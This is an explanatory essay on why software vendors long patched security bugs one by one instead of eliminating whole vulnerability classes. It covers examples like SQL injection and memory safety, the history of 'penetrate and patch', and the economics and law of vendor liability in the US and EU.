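# Why the software industry patched bugs one at a time for decades

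## What is the difference between patching a bug and removing a whole class of bugs?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not allow, such as reading other people's records or taking over the machine. An exploit is a program or technique that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to released software that corrects one or a few known flaws. For decades most software companies dealt with vulnerabilities mainly by patching each one after someone found it. Engineers also knew ways to prevent a whole type of flaw at once, including instances nobody had found yet. Some of these methods date from the 1960s, but companies adopted them slowly and unevenly.

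### From report to installed patch

Patching a single bug usually begins with a report from an outside researcher, a customer or one of the company's own testers. The company's engineers reproduce the problem, find and change the faulty lines, and test that the change breaks nothing else. The company then releases the patch and publishes a notice with a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own entry. Customers still have to install the patch, which for a business can mean testing it first and taking a system out of service for a night. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

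Attackers can be quick to exploit a flaw after a patch comes out. In the summer of 2026, VMware vCenter, a program companies use to manage their virtual servers, turned out to have a serious flaw. The patch came out on 29 July, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 3 August, according to *Top CVEs of August 2026* (Jha, 2026). On 18 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used (CISA, 2026).

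The vCenter flaw was a path traversal, in which an outsider supplies a file name that leads out of the folder the program is supposed to serve. Programmers have made the same mistake in many other products, and the vCenter patch fixed none of them.

### Two classes

A vulnerability class is a group of vulnerabilities that share one kind of programming mistake. A companion to CVE, the Common Weakness Enumeration or CWE, gives the types their names and numbers. Number 89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database, and the injection happens when a program builds the question by gluing a visitor's text into it:

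```
# Vulnerable: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
run("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the command is fixed and the text travels separately
run("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

With the first version, a visitor who types `Smith` gets the record for Smith, but one who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. The second version is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database treats the text as a name to look up, whatever characters it contains.

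Even security products contain this mistake. FortiWeb, which Fortinet sells to protect websites from attack, had a flaw that let someone without a login send it SQL commands inside a web request. CISA added the flaw to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* on 18 July 2025 and gave federal agencies until 8 August to deal with it. A patch for such a flaw can be as small as rewriting one query from the first form into the second, but any other query still in the first form remains vulnerable.

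Memory-safety bugs are flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not. They are common in C and C++, the languages in which most operating systems and browsers are written. In a buffer overflow, the program copies input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run the attacker's instructions. In a use-after-free bug, the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have filled it with other data.

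How often programmers make these mistakes depends a good deal on the language. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) compares C with PL/I, the language of Multics, an operating system whose design began in 1965. A C program can find the length of a piece of text only by searching for the zero byte that ends it. PL/I made the programmer declare a maximum length, and the compiled program cut off anything longer. Karger and Schell reviewed the published history of Multics security problems and found essentially no buffer overflows. They credit both PL/I and the hardware, which could refuse to run data as instructions, but they do not say that overflows were impossible. Multics also had few installations by later standards, so fewer people were looking for flaws, but the contrast with C is still large.

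A class-level fix is a change of language, library, compiler or design that prevents most or all bugs of one class, including those not yet found. For example, the rules of memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most memory-safety bugs. Google's Android team used Rust to cut such bugs sharply.

### One function for every query

*You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, a July 2026 essay by Alex Gaynor of the AI company Anthropic, describes a class-level fix in an ordinary codebase. AI was contributing to a flood of bug reports that year, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, but Gaynor's example is much older. Gaynor had gone to help a team that maintained a web application of a few hundred thousand lines. Every page opened its own database connection and built its SQL by joining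 pieces of text, so practically every query was open to injection. The pages also copied text straight into their HTML, which allows cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. Those two classes made up over 90% of the flaws.

The team wrote one function, SQLExecute, which took a query and a separate list of values and handled the two correctly. It then moved every query in the codebase to that function, many by automatic search and replace, without first reading each one to work out whether an attacker could reach it. A team patching bugs one at a time would have done that reading and corrected only the queries an attacker could reach.

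Finally it required all code to run queries by calling SQLExecute with a string literal, meaning a command written as fixed text in the source code. Most of the protection comes from requiring a literal, because fixed text leaves nowhere to insert what a visitor typed. A simple program can also check this requirement each time someone changes the code, without understanding what any query does. Thousands of vulnerabilities disappeared in a week or two and did not come back.

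This is one engineer's recollection, without a published count. The case was also favourable because the queries looked alike, so a text search could convert many of them. If a programmer forgets to check whether a customer may see a particular invoice, there is no such pattern to search for. Gaynor accepts that some vulnerabilities have no neat general fix, but thinks better tools can make nearly every kind much rarer.

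Gaynor therefore argues that the purpose of looking for flaws is to find and close gaps in the team's tools and libraries. A flaw that turns up after the code has gone in is proof of such a gap, and a team that only corrects the flaw has wasted the opportunity to close it. Gaynor expects the objection that a team overwhelmed by bug reports has no time for large technical changes, and answers that it should make them anyway and accept somewhat slower patches in the meantime. Slower patches are a real danger when attackers need only five days, as they did with vCenter. The delay helps only if the class of bug is common enough in the code that removing it reduces the backlog.

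### The criticism dates from 1972

The US Air Force heard much the same argument more than half a century ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Major Roger Schell commissioned a study of whether they safely could (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the consultant James P. Anderson (1972) reported a specialist panel's answer. Tiger teams, groups of friendly attackers, had broken into every system they tried. The panel called it "futile" to patch the known faults of existing systems without a better technical foundation.

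The panel had a case to point to. After one successful break-in, the owner and the manufacturer of a large system had repaired it with more than 250 changes, at a cost of 10 to 15 person-years of work. The next attempt succeeded in less than one person-week. Anderson also set out what each course would cost the Air Force for one type of system, and what it would then cost an enemy to get in:

| Course of action | Cost to the Air Force | Cost to an attacker |
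|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite | $10 million | attack blocked |

By these figures, half a million dollars of patching raised the attacker's cost by $5,000. The numbers are the panel's estimates, and the last row is a forecast that the Air Force did not test because it ordered the work to stop in August 1976. The word "futile" also applied to a demanding purpose, keeping military secrets on a machine that hostile users could program. A company selling word processors could reasonably have accepted weaker security.

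The phrase "penetrate and patch", which later critics used, appears in an article by the officer who had commissioned the study, though not in Anderson's summary of it. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, wrote of a "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave reasons why the effort achieved so little. New attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. An attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to find them all. Holes also come from difficult design problems, so the corrections are likely to have holes of their own. Schell had seen this with Multics. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected every programming flaw that Schell's team had reported, and the team got in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

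### How often the same mistakes return

In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports the review's main measure of recurrence, which is that 41.5% of the entries in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to "stubborn weaknesses". These are types of flaw that have appeared nearly every year since 2019 on the CWE Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous types.

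The catalogue includes old bugs as well as new ones. In 2025, CISA added 94 flaws that had been public since 2024 or earlier, one of them since 2007 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Some of the 41.5% therefore reflects customers who never installed a patch. The share also doesn't measure how many companies have removed a whole class of bugs from their products, because a company that does so drops out of the count.

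Gaynor counts six of the ten weakness types in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* as open to class-level fixes, including the top three. The list, which is narrower than MITRE's Top 25, ranks the types behind 182 recently exploited vulnerabilities. Operating-system command injection is first with 20. It is the same mistake as SQL injection, but with system commands instead of database queries. Use-after-free is second with 14, and out-of-bounds writes, which include most buffer overflows, are third with 12.

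In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, CISA advisers Lord, Cable and Zabierek compared a 2007 MITRE paper with MITRE's 2023 list of stubborn weaknesses. The 2007 paper named 13 "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, ones so well understood that no product should ship with them. Most of the 13 were still on the 2023 list in some form. The advisers add that engineers had known for years or even decades how to prevent most of those classes at scale.

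### Slow and uneven adoption

The industry did work on prevention. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, and much business software moved to it. Database libraries have offered parameterised queries since the 1990s. Compiler makers added checks that detect many buffer overflows as they happen and halt the program, which stops the attack but leaves the mistake in the code. Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, neutralises HTML in visitors' text by default, and React, another toolkit, keeps text and markup apart. Lord and colleagues say that some companies have already eliminated the most common classes of bugs from their products.

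The question is therefore why methods that worked spread so slowly, and why they reached some products but not others with the same flaws. CISA's review blames organisational culture and the poor uptake of the agency's "Secure by Design" programme, which asks companies to build security in from the start. This explanation is thin because it doesn't account for why the same culture lasted for twenty years in companies that competed with one another. Help Net Security points out that the review also doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges achieved so little.

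Five main factors may better explain why the industry patched bugs one at a time. Vendors rarely paid for the harm their flaws caused, so the costs fell on customers and on people who had never bought the product. Buyers rewarded new features and early release, and had few ways to tell safe code from unsafe. Public vulnerability lists and bug bounties, which are company payments to outsiders who report flaws, counted bugs individually. Prevention is hard to see, and an engineer who prevents a thousand flaws has less to show for it than one who fixes ten in an emergency. Old code was also expensive to replace. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the Air Force could not feasibly have replaced its existing computers and applications even if a fully secure system had been on sale.

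## Who paid when software failed?

Banks in the United States and parts of Europe once had opposite rules for disputed cash machine withdrawals. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared the results in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. US banks spent less on security than the European banks but had much less fraud.

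A bank that has to refund its customers has a reason to find out which frauds cost the most and stop them, while a bank that can refuse refunds may spend a good deal on security without checking whether it works. Anderson's article gives no amounts, and the four countries' banks probably differed in other ways, so the burden of proof may not explain the whole difference in spending. Anderson concluded more generally that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

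Software vendors were mostly in the position of the British banks. They could make the product safer, and somebody else paid if they didn't.

### The costs vendors left out

An externality is a cost that a decision puts on people who had no part in it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier applied the idea to software in *Information Security and Externalities* (2007). A vendor deciding how much to spend on security weighs extra developers, fewer features and a later release against what insecurity will cost it in patches, some bad press and perhaps some lost sales. It leaves out what its customers spend on security products, consultants and cleaning up after attacks. It is therefore cheaper for the vendor to accept occasional bad press and fix problems once they are public.

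This explains why vendors patched bugs one at a time. A flaw starts to cost the vendor once it is public, and a patch ends most of that cost. Similar unreported flaws cost the vendor nothing yet, though they may later cost its customers.

Peter Pearson, commenting under the essay, thought Schneier was overusing the word "externality". Someone who buys insecure software for its attractive features has taken part in the decision, so that buyer's own losses are not an externality. Pearson has a point, although he assumes that buyers could tell safe software from unsafe, which they rarely could. Losses to strangers are externalities by any definition. In early 2000, for example, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily spend $100 to protect the machine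 but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft.

The diagnosis has hardly changed since. According to *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025), the most critical of the industry's misaligned incentives is that consumers, rather than developers, bear most of the harm.

### Why US vendors rarely had to pay

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes, is the obvious way to put such costs back on the vendor. In May 2001 a security practitioner predicted such lawsuits in a *Computerworld* article, "IT Security Destined for the Courtroom". Writing as vtrandy (2026) in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin*, the same practitioner concedes that the forecast was wrong. The damage grew larger than most practitioners had imagined, but broad liability for software was never established.

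Vendors' licences are much of the reason customers bore the losses when software failed. US commercial law lets a seller disclaim the implied promise that a product is fit for its purpose and cap what it will pay if something goes wrong, often at the purchase price. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, found that courts generally enforced such terms, especially between businesses. Mesa Business Equipment, an office supply company, blamed defective software for its bankruptcy and sued for more than $2 million. In 1991 a federal appeals court agreed that the contract's disclaimers barred Mesa from recovering anything. Vendors were also careful about what they promised, and Scott knew of no reported decision that had unequivocally found a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

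A customer who could not win under the contract might sue in tort, the law of wrongs, which does not require a contract. But under the economic loss rule, a customer who had suffered only financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property, usually could not recover it from someone who caused it through carelessness. Judges reason that without the rule, a moment's inattention could bring unlimited claims from strangers, and that parties to a contract should settle between themselves who bears which risk.

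*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that the economic loss rule gives software makers something close to immunity. Courts have let lawsuits go ahead when a software flaw made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart, or when a computer chip made a truck stall in an intersection. But most programs don't control machinery, and when they fail, they shut down computers, expose records or delete files, all of which the law counts as economic loss.

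In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a federal appeals court applied the rule broadly. A disk drive had failed, and Transport Corporation sued IBM over lost data and income, arguing that the data was separate property that the drive had damaged. The court held that the data was in effect a component of the computer system, so its loss was only the loss of a product that hadn't worked. The court also upheld a contract term that excluded indirect losses, because experienced businesses had agreed to it in advance. The case involved broken hardware and no attacker, and Scott argues that it should not protect the vendor of an insecure program, since the data a customer enters is plainly not part of the program. The rule also differs between states. After criminals stole customer data from the retailer Target, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that in six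 of them the rule did not bar the claims on its face.

Vendors could also blame the attacker. When a criminal exploits someone else's carelessness, courts generally hold only the criminal responsible, unless the crime was highly foreseeable. After the bombing of a federal building, one court rejected a claim against a maker of fertiliser and blasting caps because the company was entitled to assume that its customers would not commit such crimes. Scott thinks this defence is weaker for software, because specialist websites report flaws in named products almost daily, so vendors should expect someone to exploit them.

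A victim also had to prove that a particular flaw had caused the loss. In 2005 intruders reached up to 40 million card accounts through CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor. Some commentators blamed flaws in Microsoft's Windows 2000 and its web server, while others blamed CardSystems, which had not taken security measures it had agreed to. If a court asks whether the loss would have happened but for the software flaw, the vendor may escape liability, because the break-in also required a criminal and perhaps a negligent customer. Some courts ask instead whether the flaw was a substantial factor, which is easier to show. Under either test the victim has to trace the harm to one flaw, and it is much harder to sue a vendor for failing to remove the whole class of flaws years earlier.

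Regulators filled little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalised companies that did not reasonably secure their own systems, but Musser notes that these actions don't compensate the people harmed. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* describes two law professors, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who despaired of existing law and proposed a new tort, the "negligent enablement of cybercrime".

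### A fix that costs 10

An invented example shows what liability could change. Suppose a vendor can replace the database code throughout its product so that SQL injection becomes impossible. The work costs $10 million. It saves the vendor $3 million in patches and support, and saves users $40 million in break-ins and the labour of installing patches. Without the replacement, users would bear that $40 million even if the vendor promptly patched every reported flaw. The fix is worth making, since it saves $43 million in total.

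Many proposals for liability include a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from claims if it has followed certain practices. The rule's effect depends on which practices qualify.

| Rule | Vendor's gain from the fix | Does the vendor make it? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 3 − 10 = −7 | No |
| Full liability for users' losses | 3 + 40 − 10 = +33 | Yes |
| Safe harbour for prompt patching | 3 − 10 = −7 | No |
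| Safe harbour only for products without the class | 3 + 40 − 10 = +33 | Yes |

A safe harbour for prompt patching lets the vendor avoid the 40 in liability by doing what it already does, so it has no more reason to remove the whole class of bugs than it would with no liability at all. If the vendor can earn protection only by removing the class, it has a strong reason to do so.

The vendor profits from the fix if it bears more than 17.5% of the users' losses. With a share *s*, it gains 3 + 40*s* − 10, which is positive when *s* is above 7/40. Even if the law makes vendors fully liable, the vendor will go on patching if most victims never sue or cannot prove their case and it ends up paying less than 17.5% of the losses.

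### When liability makes things worse

The example leaves out how vendors and users would respond. A vendor facing claims could raise its price, and users could become more or less careful about installing patches. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models both responses mathematically.

In the model, people decide whether to buy a program and then whether to patch it. Patching costs them money, so many don't bother, and their unpatched copies raise the risk for everyone else on the network. Some attacks are zero-days, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. August and Tunca compare three policies, which would require the vendor to compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, to pay some or all of users' patching costs, or to meet a government security standard.

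In the short run, with the quality of the software fixed, making the vendor pay for losses does not improve social welfare, meaning the total value of the software after everyone's costs. In the long run the vendor can also invest in making vulnerabilities less likely, which is what a class-level fix does. The results then depend on how common zero-day attacks are:

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
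|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for users' losses | Can raise both investment and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays patching costs | Paying all of them can be best | Paying part helps if patching is cheap; ineffective if it is expensive |
| Government standard | Can do better than either kind of liability | Partial payment of patching costs does better, unless patching is too expensive |

August's summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains why making vendors pay for users' losses often disappoints. The vendor limits its liability by raising the price, so fewer people use the program and fewer can claim. Some people who would have benefited from the program go without it, so society may be worse off even if security improves. In the summary, August advises governments against this kind of liability for networked software, but according to the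 published abstract, it can work if zero-day attacks are rare enough.

If vendors had to pay for patching, they would pay for every bug, even those nobody exploits, so a fix that eliminated a whole class of bugs would save them the cost of patching each one. August and Tunca's results suggest this advantage only indirectly. Patching costs can be large. In 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that ran on as many as 93% of cloud servers, and Musser reports that one US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. American courts tend to treat such work like the repair of a faulty product, which buyers pay for themselves. Most proposals for software liability would not change this, because they apply only after an attacker has used the flaw.

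Other economic models also favour something between no liability and full liability. Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, finds that a provider with full liability spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage. A minimum standard combined with partial liability corrects this. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, which models a monopoly vendor, finds that much depends on how widely losses vary between customers. All three models are theoretical, and the policies they favour depend on quantities that a legislator would have trouble measuring, such as the chance of a zero-day attack, but they do show that "make vendors pay" is too simple a recommendation.

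### Volunteers, small firms and slower releases

Critics of liability worry most about open-source software, which anyone may copy and reuse and volunteers often write. David Thornley, another of Schneier's readers, warned that liability would end this volunteer work, because individuals cannot risk a lawsuit over something they gave away. One answer is to hold responsible only the company that puts an open-source component into a commercial product. The White House took this position in 2023. *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*, by the law firm Pillsbury, quotes its assurance to component authors. Thornley had already raised the difficulty that companies also sell open-source software. That seems manageable if liability depends on who is selling the product and not on the type of licence.

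Small firms are harder to protect, because one large judgment could bankrupt them and leave big companies with less competition. The usual reply is to cap damages. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019 to draw up a strategy against cyberattacks, proposed a cap of 15% of the vendor's annual revenue, but the cap appeared to apply to each lawsuit separately. In 2020, attackers compromised SolarWinds software that 425 of the 500 largest US companies were using. Musser calculates that if all 425 had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed 6,375% of a year's revenue.

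Musser would allow claims only from customers with a contract or something close to one, much as clients can sue a lawyer for malpractice. This would make liability costs more predictable and spare open-source developers, who have no contract with most of their users. But it would shut out strangers, whose losses are the clearest externality. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank, lists other possible limits, such as covering only large producers or only software that does high-risk work. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) offers some economic support for being selective. It argues that the usual case for strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for damage however careful it has been, does not hold for every category of software.

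Liability would probably slow releases and raise prices. Schneier accepts this, and wants companies to think twice before adding a feature. Users already pay for insecurity through losses and security products, and Schneier thinks they would do better to pay for software that works. This argument holds only for fixes that save more than they cost. If the fix in the example cost 60 instead of 10, it wouldn't be worth making, and a vendor with full liability would sensibly cover its users' losses of 40 and leave the code alone. A badly written government standard could force the vendor to make the fix anyway.

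Another of Schneier's readers quoted a ZDNet report on the Linux programmer Alan Cox's evidence to a House of Lords committee. Cox argued that a vendor liable for its code would rationally forbid customers to install anyone else's programs alongside it, because it could not test all the combinations. Several readers preferred to leave the matter to the market, and said improvements in Microsoft's products showed that customers were already getting safer software. Another reader replied by asking whether car makers hadn't said much the same before the law made them liable for bad cars.

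### Do the newer rules reward more than fast patching?

The Solarium Commission's 2020 plan would have given vendors no reason to spend money on preventing flaws. A vendor would have met its duty if and only if it released a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Customers harmed during those 90 days could have claimed nothing, however careless the vendor had been in creating the flaw. A company with thousands of SQL injection flaws would have avoided liability as long as it patched each one on time.

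Musser adds that a vendor close to the deadline would have had an enormous incentive to rush out a poor patch, because it would owe money for an unpatched vulnerability but nothing for an ordinary bug in the patch. In 2024 an ordinary bug in an update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers in many countries and caused losses of about $10 billion. Almost none of the current proposals would have made CrowdStrike liable, because there was no attacker.

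**The 2023 liability proposal.** In its national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to shift liability for software "to promote secure development practices" (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces National Cybersecurity Strategy*, 2023). According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the plan would stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract, set a legal standard of care, and create a safe harbour for companies that took reasonable measures.

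Whether this would have rewarded class-level fixes depended on the contents of the safe harbour, which the administration left for later. One idea was to protect developers who checked before release that their code contained no publicly listed vulnerabilities, which again rewards patching. The legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky suggested an "inverse safe harbor", based on the CWE list of weakness types, to identify practices bad enough to lose a company its protection. Jim Dempsey, in an interview for Lawfare's *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, proposed a floor of fixed rules together with a safe harbour for good development processes. Such fixed rules come closest to charging vendors for whole classes of flaw. Musser objects that they would also penalise flaws that no attacker could realistically use, and would require too little of companies that guard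 very sensitive data.

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *White House Strategy Prompts Debate Over Secure Software* (2023) expected the plan to give vendors a real financial reason to build secure products, and also to cause a lot of litigation. SecurityWeek predicted resistance from business and from Republicans in Congress. Congress did not pass a liability law. In March 2026 the Trump administration replaced the strategy with its own, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says departs from the earlier attempt to shift liability. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, and it is unclear whether vendors would end up with more liability or less.

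**Supplier attestations.** The US government also tried to use its buying power. Under a 2021 executive order, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to attest that they developed it securely, and Musser notes that a breach could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. CISA's 2024 form covered practices such as protecting the computers that build the software, knowing where components came from and scanning for vulnerabilities with automated tools. A company could truthfully sign the form even if its product was full of hand-built database queries, as long as it had a process for dealing with the flaws it found.

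President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 would have tightened these checks. That June, the Trump administration removed key parts of the order and criticised "compliance checklists". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the wider effort to impose stricter security requirements on federal software suppliers has been reversed.

**The Secure by Design pledge.** Companies that signed CISA's pledge of May 2024 agreed to work towards seven goals within a year. One was to show action towards a significant, measurable reduction in at least one class of vulnerability across their products, and CISA gave the consistent use of parameterised queries as an example method. Another was to get more customers to install patches. The pledge therefore covered both kinds of work, and it was unusual in that it explicitly included class-level fixes. But it was voluntary and carried no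 penalty. In the example, a company that signed would still have lost 7 by making the fix, unless the publicity was worth more than that.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a network, and products must meet them to be sold in the EU. Vtrandy points out that the act treats software as a product however the customer receives it, which settles an issue that American courts have argued over for decades. The act does not cover volunteers who write open-source software without a commercial purpose.

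The first major duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix available. These duties encourage manufacturers to handle individual bugs quickly. They may embarrass companies with many exploited flaws, but a manufacturer can keep making the same mistake and still meet every deadline.

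Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker can get in and use techniques that reduce the effect of an attack. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines for serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The design duties could favour fixes for whole classes of bugs, and five years of compulsory patching gives manufacturers more reason to avoid bugs in the first place. But the Act does not require a memory-safe language or any other specific method, so its effect will depend heavily on the technical standards and on how strictly national authorities interpret them. Products put on the market before 11 December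 2027 are exempt from the design duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still apply to them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. It removes several of the obstacles to claims that protected American vendors. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because an attacker contributed to the harm. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

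A prompt patch doesn't cancel a claim for harm a defect has already done, so the directive gives manufacturers a reason to remove flaws before anyone finds them, which is more than the 90-day rule would have achieved. However, courts still have to decide when a vulnerability makes a product defective. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded, and a factory owner can't claim for production lost to an attack.

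If the directive covered 4 of the users' 40 in losses, the vendor in the example would still lose 3 by making the fix (3 + 4 − 10 = −3), so it would still prefer to patch. The calculation is different for makers of door locks, cars or insulin pumps, because a flaw in their software can injure someone.

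## Why did vendors put new features ahead of safer code?

Courts didn't make vendors pay for their customers' losses, but buyers could still have pushed vendors to write safer code by paying extra for it or by abandoning vendors whose programs kept letting attackers in. For most of the 1990s, buyers instead rewarded new features and early release. A vendor that delayed its product to make it safer risked losing the market to a rival.

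### The race to be first

In the same 2001 article that compared the banks, Ross Anderson traced this race to the economics of information goods. Many programs become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. The wider choice of programs attracted more buyers to the PC, which in turn attracted more developers, until the Mac had lost most of its markets.

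Software is also expensive to write and almost free to copy. If vendors competed on price alone, prices would fall towards the cost of making another copy, and no vendor would recover its development costs. A vendor therefore needs an advantage that rivals can't match by cutting prices, such as a large body of existing users.

Those users find it costly to leave, because they would have to buy new programs, convert their files and retrain their staff. Economists call this lock-in. In theory, a company's customer base is worth the total cost of switching all its customers to a rival. If leaving would cost each of a million customers $300, the base is worth about $300 million, and a rival with a safer program has to offer each customer $300 of extra value before switching makes sense.

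Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so an early lead can matter more than the quality of the first version. Anderson used this to explain what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, because a vendor that loses the race may never get to sell a version 3. Cynics blamed a moral failing in Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder. Anderson's reasoning also applies to a client who asks a consultant to fit as much security as possible into a product in one week for $10,000.

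### Keeping outside developers happy

A platform such as Windows is worth little without the programs that other companies write for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. Anderson gives this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT did have access controls, which are rules about which users and programs can access which files. But most applications ran with an administrator's full powers, so the rules often made no difference. If Microsoft had forced every developer to work within them, Windows would have been less attractive to developers.

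The argument applies only to security measures that outside developers notice. Microsoft could have removed buffer overflows from its own web server without troubling anyone else, so the race to release better explains such bugs.

Anderson and Moore also predict, in *Information Security Economics*, that a platform vendor will start with minimal protection while it builds its position. Once it dominates, it will add more protection, designed to make it harder for customers to leave. Microsoft's Passport, which let people use one login for many websites, had 40 million users by 2001. At first, websites that joined had to run Microsoft's web server, and Anderson thought Passport was really a bid to control the web server market and the data about what people bought.

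### Buyers who could not tell safe code from unsafe

A buyer can watch a demonstration of a new feature, but can't see whether a program is free of SQL injection vulnerabilities. Anderson explains the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons come onto the market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

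A software vendor that spends more on safe code needs a higher price to cover the extra work, but buyers have no reason to pay more because any rival can also describe its product as secure.

The software market can be worse than the used-car market. A used-car seller knows the car's faults, but Anderson and Moore point out that a software vendor sometimes doesn't know how secure its own product is, in which case even an honest vendor has little to tell its customers.

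Independent testing is the usual remedy for a lemons market. Under the Orange Book, the US government's security criteria for computers, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the European scheme that followed, and then the international Common Criteria, vendors paid a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, so they could look for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the Common Criteria had not worked well in any of them. Managers who bought software for their companies also had a reason not to look closely, because choosing a famous supplier protected them from blame if something went wrong.

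### How patches made early release pay

Being able to repair software after selling it made early release even more attractive. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Developing a patch costs roughly the same however many customers install it, whereas a manufacturer of physical goods has to repair or replace every item.

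Suppose that delaying a release to remove the remaining bugs would cost a seller $5 per customer in lost early sales. Suppose also that a software patch costs $1 million in total, while a car maker pays $100 for each car it recalls.

| Customers | Cost of waiting | Cost of patching software later | Cost of recalling cars later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 200,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $20 million |
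| 2 million | $10 million | $1 million | $200 million |

The car maker should wait, whatever the size of its market. The software vendor should wait if it has 20,000 customers but release early if it has 2 million. The vendors of the most widely used programs therefore have the strongest reason to release them with bugs. The table leaves out the customers' costs because the vendor doesn't pay them.

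The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, from 2006, also finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason seems to be that a monopolist's high price keeps its market small, so it gains less from a patch that serves everyone at once. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to their model, the firm whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invested more in patches.

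Competition does seem to speed up patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors and found that vendors patched faster when more rivals had the same flaw. Customers can see how long a patch takes, so vendors can compete on it.

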